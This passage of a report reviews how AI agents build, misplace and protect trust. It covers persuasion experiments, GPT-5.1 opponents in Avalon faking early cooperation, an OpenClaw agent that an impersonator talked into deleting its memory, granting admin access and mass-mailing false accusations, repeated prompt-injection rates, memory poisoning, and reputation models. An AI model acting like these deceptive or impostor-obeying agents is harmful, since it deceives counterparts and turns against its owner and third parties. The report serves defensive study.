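The experiment has an important gap because no condition put an equally long but neutral or unfriendly conversation before the argument. Some of the effect of small talk may come simply from having earlier messages in the session. The system prompt results partly address this concern, since those conditions involved no conversation. Describing a trusting relationship added up to 20 points, while only stating that the other party was an AI added about one, so the claim of a shared past evidently has an effect of its own.

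Such a claim is a problem for a memoryless agent, which has no record to check it against. In this test, though, the claim came from the operator's instructions, and a model has more reason to believe its operator than a stranger. The scripts are closer to what a counterpart could attempt, and their effect was smaller and less consistent.

### Why asking an agent whom it trusts is a poor safeguard

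An operator might hope to catch misplaced trust by asking the agent about it. Buyl and colleagues tested this with an 18-question scale that psychologists use to measure trust between partners in close relationships. It covers predictability, dependability and faith, which is confidence that the partner will not disappoint in new situations. They also used 36 versions of an investment game, in which the trustor decided how much of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 to entrust to the other side.

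The measures disagreed, most clearly for DeepSeek. Its questionnaire answers barely changed after any of the trust-building, and in the investment games with larger sums, trust-building reduced the amount it handed over. Yet small talk made it especially easy to persuade, a change that neither the questionnaire nor the games showed.

The team ranked all 24 versions of trust-building by how well they worked on each measure, then calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A figure of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means opposite rankings. The two persuasion tests agreed closely, at 0.88. The figures ran from −0.34 to 0.13 between the persuasion tests and the three parts of the questionnaire, and from −0.26 to −0.04 between the persuasion tests and investment. The lowest figure, −0.54, was between faith in the partner and the amount invested when the stake was $1,000.

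With only 24 versions, a correlation of −0.3 could easily arise by chance. The evidence therefore shows only that an operator can learn very little from a model's reported trust about how easily it can be persuaded, not that models reporting more trust are harder to persuade. The investment results also limit how far the persuasion results can be generalized, because small talk did not reliably lead the models to risk more money. Changing an opinion about a politician is also very different from paying a dishonest supplier.

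### Earning trust with real cooperation

A patient cheat can also earn trust by actually being helpful. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, studied this in 188 games of The Resistance: Avalon played by copies of GPT-5.1. In the five-player version, three players are loyal and two are hidden opponents. The opponents know each other, but most of the loyal players don't know who is on which side. The group repeatedly chooses a team to send on a mission, and any opponent on the team can secretly make the mission fail. The loyal side needs three successful missions out of five, and even then the opponents can win by correctly guessing which loyal player knew their identities from the start.

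The first mission has a team of two, so an opponent who sabotages it immediately comes under suspicion. If the opponent lets it succeed, both members look loyal and may get places on later missions. Unlike small talk, this way of gaining trust helps the loyal side, which gets one of the three successes it needs.

Ellawela varied how much the model reasoned before each decision. The model took an average of 7.5 seconds at the low setting, 37.5 at medium and 107 at high. Opponents let early missions succeed in nine of the 12 games (75%) at medium or high effort and in 27 of the 76 games (36%) at low effort. In one medium-effort game, an opponent let two missions succeed before sabotaging a third.

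The 36% comes mostly from other parts of the study, including a long tournament and games that varied the amount of memory. In the six low-effort games that Ellawela ran for comparison, no opponent used the strategy. This makes the effect of extra reasoning look larger, but six games at each level are very few. The strategy appeared in five of six medium-effort games and four of six high-effort games, so the effect did not keep growing with effort.

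The opponents had instructions to deceive the others while appearing trustworthy, so the result shows what the model can do when asked, not how often it would choose to deceive. Still, it suggests that a few good early dealings are not strong evidence of honesty when the counterpart is a capable model with more to gain later.

### When a good reputation helps the wrong player

In the main tournament, the same five players played 50 games together. Each game revealed everyone's role at the end, and each player then wrote a short assessment of itself and an observation about each of the others. Before the next game, each player received its last three self-assessments and all its observations about the others. The players used these notes in their discussions, where Ellawela found 105 remarks that cited earlier games as a reason for a decision.

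To measure reputation, Ellawela counted favourable words such as "reliable" and "straightforward" in the notes from the first 20 games. Alice had 76, Diana 63, Bob 42 and Eve 29. In the remaining 30 games, Alice and Diana together had 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 for Bob and Eve. The difference was still 38% after Ellawela excluded the cases in which players chose themselves. The comparison leaves out Charlie, who had the third-highest word count.

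The players had little reason to rely on these reputations. The game assigned roles at random each time, so every player had a two-in-five chance of drawing a hostile role in the next game, whatever its record. The players were also copies of one model under different names, so they had no lasting differences in character. A well-regarded player who drew a hostile role could join more teams and do more damage. Some players noticed this late in the tournament. In game 35, Bob warned that choosing people based on past games could be a trap if one of them was hostile this time.

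The notes may still have been useful as a record of how each player behaved in each role. In them, players described Bob as "straightforward" 27 times when he had been loyal and never when he had been an opponent. But they wrote the notes after learning everyone's role, so hindsight may have influenced the descriptions a lot. The 46% is also a correlation within one group of five. Ellawela did not adjust it for the roles players drew in the later games, and a player who happened to draw loyal roles more often would probably have joined more teams anyway.

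Two matching sets of 60 games, one with notes and one without, provide better evidence on memory as a defence. Each set had ten games at every group size from five to ten. The hidden opponents won 40 games when players had notes and 48 when they did not. With notes in play, the opponents won less often in groups of six, seven, nine and ten, equally often in groups of five, and slightly more often in groups of eight. Ten games at each size are too few to rule out chance, but the overall difference suggests that memory helped the loyal side a little.

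Both findings can be true. Notes about past conduct help when that conduct comes from something lasting, such as the counterpart's instructions or its principal's intentions. In Avalon, the players kept their names but their aims changed with every game, so a good record helped a player whatever its current aim.

### An impostor refused in one channel and accepted in another

The experiments so far confined each agent to a game or a short conversation. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of working agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging services and other software. They had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, control of their own virtual machines, and persistent memory stored in text files.

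A researcher repeatedly asked Ash, an agent the researcher did not own, for sensitive information about other users. Ash identified the requests as suspicious, refused to deal further with the researcher's account and referred it to the owner. The researcher then returned to the same channel under the owner's display name. Ash refused again because the account's permanent user ID had not changed.

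The researcher then used the same false name in a new private channel, where Ash accepted the researcher as its owner. Ash followed instructions to delete the files that held its memory and configuration, change its name and give someone else administrative access.

Shapira and colleagues date the successful attack to 10 February. Ash was the same agent throughout, but in the new channel it could no longer see the earlier conversation or its own judgment that this person was suspicious. It relied on the display name and the tone of the messages instead of checking the account's user ID against the owner's.

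Ash had persistent memory, and OpenClaw loaded several of its files before every reply, but the warning about the impostor wasn't available there. The impostor then ordered Ash to delete the files, and Ash lost much of the rest of its memory.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions so that it can check the ID in every channel. This would stop someone from posing as the owner on Discord, but Ash would still not know that it had already refused a particular stranger unless it had a note about the stranger's account that it could read in every channel. Neither measure would work easily on services without permanent IDs.

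The same weakness was still there nine days later. On 19 February, a researcher again impersonated the owner and told Ash about a made-up emergency that included false accusations against a named person. Ash sent the accusations to its full mailing list.

These episodes show that such failures can happen, but they don't establish how common they are. The researchers were looking for single examples of failure, and they gave strangers direct access to the agents, against OpenClaw's security advice. The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. One refused more than 14 variations of a request that relied on false claims of authority. Two others, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, although they checked the claim by asking through one of the accounts that had supposedly been taken over.

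Most of the counterparts here were people rather than agents, as they were in Project Vend, Anthropic's trial of an agent that ran a small shop, where customers repeatedly talked the agent into concessions. An agent could presumably make the same appeals and repeat them with less effort, but neither project measured how well agents persuade one another this way.

### How repeated attempts add up

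Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner and failed before one succeeded. Even an agent that usually refuses is at risk when a counterpart can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

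1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% after 10 attempts, 64% after 20 and 95% after 59. To keep the total risk over 20 attempts down to 5%, an operator would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.26%. A test that tries each trick once can therefore make an agent look much safer than it will be in use.

The best published figures on repeated attempts concern prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Prompt injection differs from winning an agent's trust in conversation, but the figures show how risk grows with the number of attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from July 2026. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark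 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than 15 attempts achieved against Opus 5.

These comparisons come from Anthropic, which makes the model that did best. Its newer models may do better still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in the document.

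Older results cover longer series of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The last column of the table applies the formula to the single-attempt rate:

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
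|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |

The risk grew with repetition in every case, but more slowly than the formula predicts. Safeguards lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts to 57.1%. Repetition helps an attacker only if each attempt has some chance of success, and in a restricted coding setting the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards.

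### When attempts are not independent

The simplest explanation for the shortfall is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose one agent in ten gives in on half of all attempts and the other nine never do. The average chance of success on a first attempt is still 5%, but after 20 attempts almost every weak agent has given in, so the overall success rate is 10%, not 64%. When the chance of success varies between targets, the easy ones give in early and later attempts increasingly go to the hard ones. The formula then overstates the risk for the group and understates it for the weak agents.

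An attacker who learns from failure has the opposite effect. In one test that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher tried to steer Ash using a set of rules it had agreed to follow. Ash refused about half the time. After a refusal, the researcher reworded the instruction, sometimes in light of the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. If the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. At a constant 5%, the attacker would need 20 attempts to have about the same chance.

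A memoryless agent makes this kind of learning easier. It begins every session in the same state, so an attacker can change one thing at a time and compare the results. If the agent explains a refusal, the attacker can use that explanation in a later session, when the agent no longer remembers giving it.

Memory can break the sequence from the other side. Suppose an agent refuses all further dealings with a counterpart once it has recognised an attempt to deceive it, and suppose it recognises a failed attempt with probability d. The attacker keeps trying until it either succeeds or gets locked out. In each round it succeeds with probability p and gets locked out with probability (1 − p)d. If neither happens, it faces the same odds again, so its chance of ever succeeding is

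p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p at 5%, an agent that recognises every failed attempt limits the attacker's total chance of success to 5%, however persistent the attacker is. An agent that recognises half of them limits it to about 10%, and one that recognises a tenth limits it to about 34%. Without memory across sessions, an attacker who makes one attempt per session eventually succeeds, as long as the chance of success per attempt doesn't fall towards zero.

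So even a fairly unobservant agent gains a lot from remembering whom it has caught. Ash recognised the impostor twice, which would have been enough under this rule if the refusal had applied in every channel. The rule also depends on recognising attackers when they come back. An attacker with ten unconnected accounts gets at least ten attempts, and if each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 40%.

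## Agents that keep their own scores of counterparts

An agent needs only a list of names to lock out every counterpart it has caught breaking a deal. That rule is too harsh for ordinary business, where honest counterparts sometimes deliver late or misread an order. A more forgiving agent can keep a score for each counterpart, save it when the session ends and read it when they next meet. This is direct reciprocity with a written record, and it requires persistent memory and a name to file each score under, but no help from anyone else.

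### The Beta formula

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that researchers still use for such scores:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of past dealings that went well and badly, and the score estimates the chance that the next one will go well. The formula assumes that the counterpart has a fixed but unknown chance θ of doing its part in each dealing, and that every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first dealing. For a given θ, the probability of the observed record is proportional to θ^good × (1 − θ)^bad. The score is the average of θ weighted by these probabilities.

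A newcomer scores 0.5, and a counterpart whose only dealing was a betrayal scores 0.33. A counterpart with eight good dealings and two bad ones scores 0.75, the same as one with two good dealings and no bad ones. Because different records can produce the same score, an agent should store the counts of good and bad dealings as well as the score.

### Why an average misses a timed betrayal

In the trust game, an investor does best to invest when it puts the chance of sharing at one half or more. In each session of the hundred-session example, the cheat shares four times and then keeps the money. Its score is 5/7, or about 0.71, after one session and rises to 0.75 after two and 0.80 after 100, so the investor keeps investing. Although the investor has recorded 100 betrayals by the end, the cheat earns 6,000 and the investor 4,000, the same as if the investor had no memory.

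The average is accurate, since the cheat shares in 80% of rounds. But the Beta model assumes that the chance of sharing is fixed, and this cheat always shares in the first four rounds and never in the fifth. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) call the model static because of this assumption.

An investor can do better by changing what it counts. The table compares four counting rules, each facing a cheat that adapts to it. An honest counterpart earns 50 a session under every rule.

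| What the investor records | Cheat's score after one session | Cheat's later earnings per session |
|---|---|---|
| Every round, with equal weight | 0.71 | 60 |
| Every round, halving the weight of older rounds each time | 0.49 | 52 |
| A separate score for each round number | 0.33 for round five | 51 on average |
| One entry per session, halving the weight of older sessions each time | 0.33 | 35 on average |

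The second rule uses what Jøsang and Ismail call a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the old counts whenever a new entry arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the cheat would still score 0.67. With a factor of 0.5, its score drops just below one half, so the investor holds back in the first round of the next session. But the cheat can regain the investor's trust by sharing the return on the original dollar, which costs it only 2. It then shares three more times, keeps the money in round five and still earns slightly more than it would by being honest.

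Scoring each round number separately focuses suspicion on round five. The cheat can respond by keeping the money in that round in one session, then sharing in the same round of the next session while the investor holds back. This returns the round-five score to exactly one half, and the cycle starts again.

The last rule marks a session as bad if it contains any betrayal, even if the other four rounds were good. After a betrayal, the investor refuses for a whole session. To regain trust, the cheat has to share through all five rounds for a total of 10, which makes cheating a bad plan. The halving matters here too, because without it a counterpart could behave well for 50 sessions, cheat in the next 50 and earn 5,500 instead of 5,000. But the rule punishes accidents heavily, since a counterpart that fails unintentionally in 5% of rounds spoils about 23% of its sessions.

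Jøsang and Ismail also suggest weighting each dealing by its stake. This makes no difference in this game, where every round has the same stake, but it matters when a cheat builds its record on small deals. Suppose a cheat honours four $10 orders and then disappears with $1,000, and the agent counts each $10 as one dealing. The cheat's score falls from 0.83 to 0.05, but only after the money has gone. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by praising each other. To avoid the first big loss, an agent has to compare the next stake with those in the counterpart's record and limit what it risks accordingly.

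### Scores that exposed a saboteur

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can form useful scores of their counterparts and act on them. In its framework, TASMAN, five agents negotiate for organisations such as a delivery company and a couriers' guild. Each deal settles five issues with four options each, giving 1,024 possible deals, and needs four of the five votes to pass. One agent has secret instructions to prevent any agreement. The other four can always reach a deal without its vote, because every game has at least seven deals that suit all four of them.

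The same five parties played 20 games in a row, with up to 15 rounds in each. The only thing an agent carried from one game to the next was a score between 0 and 1 for each counterpart, starting at 0.5. The team compared three ways of updating it:

- **Beta.** The model counted good and bad conduct, such as keeping a commitment or reversing an endorsement without explanation, and a program computed the score with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
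- **Rubric.** The model rated each counterpart on five set measures, such as how often its rejection had sunk a deal.
- **Free-form.** The model chose its own criteria.

The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, neither of which is a current leading model. Two other models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning on, agreed in about 95% of games even without scores, which left little room for scores to help.

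By the fifth game in the main setting, the agents scored the saboteur below every honest counterpart in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, compared with 25% for random guessing. Over all 20 games, free-form scoring was the most accurate method for Gemini, at about 98%, and the least accurate for Grok, at 75% to 89%. The rubric worked best for Grok and worst for Gemini. The Beta method came second for both models, at 89.5% to 95.4%, so it seems the safest choice for an operator who does not know which method suits a model.

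These figures measure ranking, which is easier than judging one counterpart alone. Under the Beta method, honest parties' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while the saboteur's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, roughly a newcomer's score. The agents had reported far more good conduct by honest parties than bad conduct by the saboteur. An agent with only one counterpart would have had no others to compare it with.

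The scores also depended on what an agent regarded as trustworthy. Two of the honest agents were hard bargainers, instructed to hold out for more than a barely acceptable deal. When Grok scored freely and had advice on using the scores, its hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from the other honest agents. In their private reasoning, the hard bargainers often treated constant rejection as a sign of reliability. The Beta method, which defines good and bad conduct in advance, largely removed this difference.

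Unlike the players in the Avalon study, TASMAN's saboteur had the same aim in every game, so its past behaviour predicted its later behaviour well. It also had no reason to save its obstruction for the end. TASMAN's version of the Beta formula gives each game a total weight of one, regardless of how many events the model counts. It would give the trust-game cheat a score of 0.60 after one session, rising towards 0.75 with more sessions, so it would also miss the timed betrayal.

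### Why accurate scores did not bring more agreements

Knowing which agent was the saboteur did little to help the negotiations until the agents also had instructions for using the scores. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal, with ranges covering the three scoring methods.

| Model and group | No scores | Scores only | Scores with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 47.0 to 53.0 | 45.0 to 50.5 |
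| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 43.0 to 48.5 | 42.5 to 52.5 |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 41.0 to 46.5 | 50.5 to 53.5 |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 35.5 to 45.0 | 58.0 to 68.5 |

No scores-only condition raised agreement significantly. With ten series of games per condition, the margins of error were mostly between 5 and 12 points, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. Gemini's results with one hard bargainer hint at such a benefit.

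The voting rule explains most of the failures. A deal can survive one rejection but not two, and the saboteur usually voted against it, so one honest party could block a deal that suited all four honest parties. With two hard bargainers, this happened in around 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's. The honest party that rejected the deal had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

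The guidance explained what the scores meant and how to use them when proposing and voting. To test whether it improved the scores themselves or how Grok used them, Sarker and colleagues gave Grok the guidance along with the scores it had formed without guidance. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, nearly the whole gain from the guidance, so the original scores had been good enough. With two, agreement rose by 3.5 to 8 points, which could be chance.

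Guidance did not reliably help when the scores carried no real information. When the team fixed every score at 0.5, agreement fell about five points below the no-score level in three of four cases, and random scores made no clear difference. Gemini gained little even from good scores and guidance, because it ignored or overrode its trust in 74% to 94% of the holdouts that prevented a deal, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok. An operator who adds a score to an agent's memory should therefore also write a rule for turning the score into a decision and check that the model follows it.

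### How one false entry lasts

An attacker can also try to change a stored score. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied ElizaOS, a framework for agents that hold cryptocurrency and post on social media. Its agents kept one memory for all their users and channels. The researchers planted a false record through a conversation on Discord. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address.

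The team then tested four models on 135 multi-step tasks. Planted memories succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced model, while instructions hidden in outside data hardly ever worked on the strongest models. All four models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may be outdated. But any agent with a memory still treats its own history as something it has already accepted, which is why planted memories worked better.

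A single false entry can greatly change the score an agent keeps for a counterpart. A counterpart with one betrayal scores 0.33, and a false note of 20 good dealings would raise that to 0.91. TASMAN's limit of one unit per game would reduce the damage, since one false game would raise the score only to about 0.51. An attacker could also use false entries to ruin a rival's score.

An agent's scores can be wrong even without an attacker. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record evidence, warns that memory can preserve a weak inference as though it were an established fact. For example, an agent might record a betrayal when a bank had only delayed a payment. False blame can last longer than false praise because further dealings would expose either mistake, but an agent may never deal again with a counterpart it distrusts.

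### What protects the record

Warnings only partly protect agents from contaminated memory. AAIF reports a test by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev in which telling an agent that stored context came from another agent cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. In the study by Patlan and colleagues, security instructions stopped only about 30% of planted-memory attacks on one small model. Fine-tuning the same model to resist the attacks cut their success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%, but that test covered only single-step tasks. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, Princeton's account of the work, d'Oleire Uquillas cautions that the protection may not hold in more complex tasks and advises against letting memory alone authorise a payment.

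Screening entries by their content is weaker still, because a false report of a good delivery reads just like a true one. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a content filter rejected none of 360 false memories. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026), a system that judged trust by wording gave a confidently worded falsehood a reliability rating of 0.96 out of 1.

Singh's remedy is to rate both the source and the content and use the lower rating, so even a convincing claim gets no more trust than its source. With this rule, flooding the memory with false entries succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 100% for simple memories. *Forget to Improve* (2026) similarly found that taking the source into account cut successful injections from about 80% to zero, with between two and 15 false entries in memory. Sources are easy to distinguish when scoring counterparts, because a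 confirmation from the agent's own bank is a different source from the seller's claim to have delivered.

How the system uses an entry's source matters. *Utility Under Attack* also tested a memory that ranked entries partly by source, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from having no defence. With a corrected weighting, the penalty was so heavy that an entry from an untrusted source could not outrank a moderately relevant one from a trusted source. This penalty would also suppress honest information, including most of what a new counterpart offers.

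**Signing entries.** A source label is useless if it gets lost or an attacker can rewrite it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how the label can be lost when an agent reads a hostile web page and writes a summary of it, because the summary then counts as the agent's own. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) add a cryptographic signature to each entry and record which earlier entries influenced it, so that distrust of the web page carries over to the summary. Attack success fell to zero on all three of their test workloads, and the checks took less than a millisecond per operation. They tested the mechanism in isolation, with deterministic software, so the result is little evidence of how well it would trace influence inside a live model. A signature also proves only who wrote an entry, so it is still valid if the agent was fooled when it wrote the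 entry.

**Letting entries expire.** In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), each entry has a trust score that falls with age, and the agent stops using the entry once its score drops below a threshold. *Forget to Improve* tested a more selective method that took the entry's source into account. Within three rounds, false entries already in memory fell to a fifth of their initial level, while genuine ones stayed.

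Discarding warnings by age alone removes true ones along with false ones. Singh's system moves every belief back towards complete uncertainty (50%) unless new evidence supports it. With a retention factor of 0.9 a week, a 90% belief that a counterpart is honest would fall to 64% after ten weeks without contact, and a 10% belief would rise to 36%. This lets a falsely accused agent regain some trust, but a cheat can do the same by waiting. An agent could reasonably keep records of betrayals it confirmed itself for longer than records of those it only heard about.

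Such defences also run when nobody is attacking. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four of them on ordinary conversations. They added at most 4.5% to the text the model processed, and none caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points. One defence asked a model to judge each memory as the agent retrieved it. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and a blind review judged only two of 50 sampled removals justified. For an agent that keeps scores, a withheld memory could be the one that records a betrayal. The source check had no drawbacks in the test, but only because every message counted as coming from the user, so it never had to reject anything. If an agent dealt with strangers all day, many more messages would come from sources the check might have to reject.

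### Strangers and new names

Even an accurate, well-protected record covers only the counterparts that the agent has already met. Suppose 1,000 investors each keep a perfect private record, and a cheat meets each of them once, for five rounds. The cheat earns 60 per session and 60,000 in total, while an honest counterpart would earn 50,000. Every investor records the betrayal, but the record doesn't help because the investor never meets the cheat again. Pooling the records into shared ratings would warn the second investor, who would then have to rely on reports it could not check.

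Private records also depend on the counterpart keeping its name. Under the Beta formula, whitewashing improves a counterpart's score whenever its bad dealings outnumber its good ones, because its score is then below a newcomer's 0.5. After one betrayal and no good dealings, a new name raises the score from 0.33 to 0.5, which is just enough for the investor in the trust game to invest again.

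## Agents that change their name, or change behind the same name

Better records can't stop a cheat from improving its score by taking a new name, because the new name has no record. The investor can only respond by trusting all new names less, including those of honest newcomers.

### What free names cost honest newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large community whose members meet at random to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They stay for a limited time, occasionally make mistakes, and can change their names freely. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues", which means that established members treat all newcomers badly for a while, including honest ones, and the newcomers put up with it. A member in good standing then has something to lose by changing its name. The paper proves that no other equilibrium sustains significantly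 more cooperation.

The trust game shows roughly how large the dues must be. A cheat that betrays the investor in the last round of every session earns 60 each time, compared with 50 for an honest counterpart. Suppose the investor holds back in a new name's first two rounds, and after that invests only if the counterpart shared the return on the original dollar both times. The counterpart earns 2 in each of those two rounds instead of 10. A cheat that changes its name after every session then earns 2 + 2 + 10 + 10 + 20 = 44, so honesty earns more. One round of dues would not be enough, because the cheat would still earn 52.

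An honest newcomer loses 16 in those two rounds, but only once. The investor loses 8, because it gets 6 a round instead of 10. The investor could build the same dues into its scores by using (good + 1) / (good + bad + 4), which starts a new name at 0.25 and takes two good dealings to reach 0.5. This removes the advantage of a new name. But the score is an average, so the investor would still miss a betrayal in every fifth round.

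Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees, which allow a community to trust newcomers immediately. In the trust game, a fee above 10 for each name removes the profit from cheating at the end of every session. At a fee of 11, an honest counterpart that stays for 100 sessions keeps 4,989 of its 5,000. But the fee excludes the counterparts with least to gain from joining, because one with only a single round of business would pay 11 to earn 10.

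Their other suggestion was a free name that can't be replaced. An issuer gives each person one name per community, and encryption prevents the issuer from learning which name belongs to whom. A new name therefore belongs to a newcomer, so the investor has no reason to hold old betrayals against it. A cheat can still betray someone once, but it can't return under a new name. For AI agents, the issuer would have to give each principal one name, since a principal can run as many agents as it likes.

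### Why a better reputation can make betrayal more tempting

The stakes in the trust game are the same in every round, but in a real market a good reputation brings an agent more business, and so more money that it could steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem.

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe an agent's reputation. The level, F, is how well customers rate the agent on average. The maturity, M, is how much evidence supports that rating, with recent evidence counting most. Together they determine the volume of business, v, that customers entrust to the agent. In the paper's numerical examples, v = √(F × M), so an agent with perfect ratings (F = 1) but little evidence behind them (M = 0.01) gets v = 0.1, a tenth of the maximum.

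In each period the agent chooses between honest service and betrayal. An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of business and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. An agent that betrays takes a share θ of the business it is handling, then pays a cost k and restarts with a poor reputation. The market may also demand a deposit equal to a share d of the business, which the agent forfeits if it betrays. Locking up the deposit costs an honest agent an amount a for each unit. The value today of one unit of income in the next period is β.

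The agent stays honest when

fv − adv − c + βV(next) ≥ (θ − d)v − k + βV(restart).

Here c is what the agent spends on quality, and V is the value of all its future business from a given reputation. The left side is the fee, minus the costs of the deposit and of good service, plus the value of continuing with its reputation intact. The right side is what the agent can steal, minus the lost deposit and the cost of restarting, plus the value of starting again.

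A better reputation raises both the fees an agent can expect if it stays honest and the amount it could take through betrayal. To find out which grows faster, Gatta and colleagues look at the limiting case in which reputation changes so slowly that it is practically fixed. An honest agent then spends nothing on quality and earns (f − ad)v each period, which is worth (f − ad)v/(1 − β) in total. Without a deposit, each extra unit of business adds f/(1 − β) to the value of honesty and θ to the value of betrayal. If θ is larger, the temptation to betray grows with the agent's reputation.

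One of the paper's examples has θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, β = 0.9, a = 0.03 and k = 0.05, with a restarted agent getting a volume of 0.01. All future fees on a unit of business are then worth 0.06/0.1 = 0.6, which is less than the 0.7 the agent could steal. Putting these values into the formulas gives the following totals:

| Volume of business | Honest, no deposit | Betrayal, no deposit | Honest, 10% deposit | Betrayal, 10% deposit |
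|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.114 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.305 | 0.285 | 0.255 |
| 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.655 | 0.570 | 0.555 |

Without a deposit, an agent gains from betrayal once its volume of business exceeds 0.446, as it does in about 48% of possible combinations of level and maturity. Agents with less business stay honest only because they would lose more by restarting than they would gain from betrayal. A 10% deposit removes the incentive to betray at every volume, and about 8% would be enough.

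These deposits are probably too small in practice, because the model requires every cheater to pay to restart. In this example, a new name is worth only about a tenth of the restart cost, so a sensible cheater would take the money and leave for good. It would earn 0.7 per unit, compared with 0.6 for honesty, so cheating would be more profitable at every volume. To deter a cheater that can leave, the deposit has to be at least a seventh (about 14%) of the business.

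Repeat business helps most here. Gatta and colleagues note that β is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often. When β is 0.95, future fees are worth 1.2 per unit, and betrayal is never profitable in this example, even without a deposit.

### What the full model adds

The team also solved the model without assuming that reputation is fixed, using a grid of 300 levels by 300 maturities for most of the results. Larger deposits and a higher β generally narrowed the range of reputations at which betrayal was profitable. When each period's feedback had a weight of 0.1%, the simple formula almost exactly matched the full solution. As the weight rose to 1%, 10% and 20%, the formula matched less closely, and a better reputation no longer always made betrayal more tempting.

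More surprisingly, betrayal was generally more attractive when the cheat could keep its old record than when it had to restart. If a betrayal counts as one bad rating with a weight of 10%, an agent with a level and a maturity of 0.9 sees its volume fall only from 0.90 to 0.86, whereas a restart would cut it to 0.01. The model gives the cheat one outcome or the other, but a real cheat can choose. It will keep its name unless it would lose more from the bad rating than from taking a new name, so what it would lose by changing names limits how much any rating can deter it.

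Deposits have a cost for honest agents too. A larger deposit makes extra business less profitable, so an honest agent has less reason to attract it by improving its service. In the model, quality stays the same or falls as the deposit grows. A market should therefore require only as large a deposit as it needs to prevent betrayal. Honest work would lose money if locking up the deposit cost more than the fee. The model excludes this case, which the paper leaves for later work.

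All of this is theory. Gatta and colleagues chose the values to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any market. A service that sells weather data for a few cents a request might be able to steal almost nothing, whereas an agent that manages a customer's savings might be able to steal nearly all of them. The condition is mainly useful for identifying what an operator would have to measure.

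### When the name stays and the agent changes

So far, we have assumed that the same agent stays behind a name for as long as the name lasts. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that this assumption fails so badly for language-model agents that reputation cannot work for them at all.

The paper lists eight conditions that reputation needs, including a lasting identity, behaviour steady enough for the past to predict the future, new names that are hard to get, and an agent that changes its behaviour when punished. It then breaks an agent down into its model, control software, memory, prompt, tools and current context. An operator can replace any of these without touching the others. The company that hosts the model can also update it without notice, so even the operator may not know that the agent has changed.

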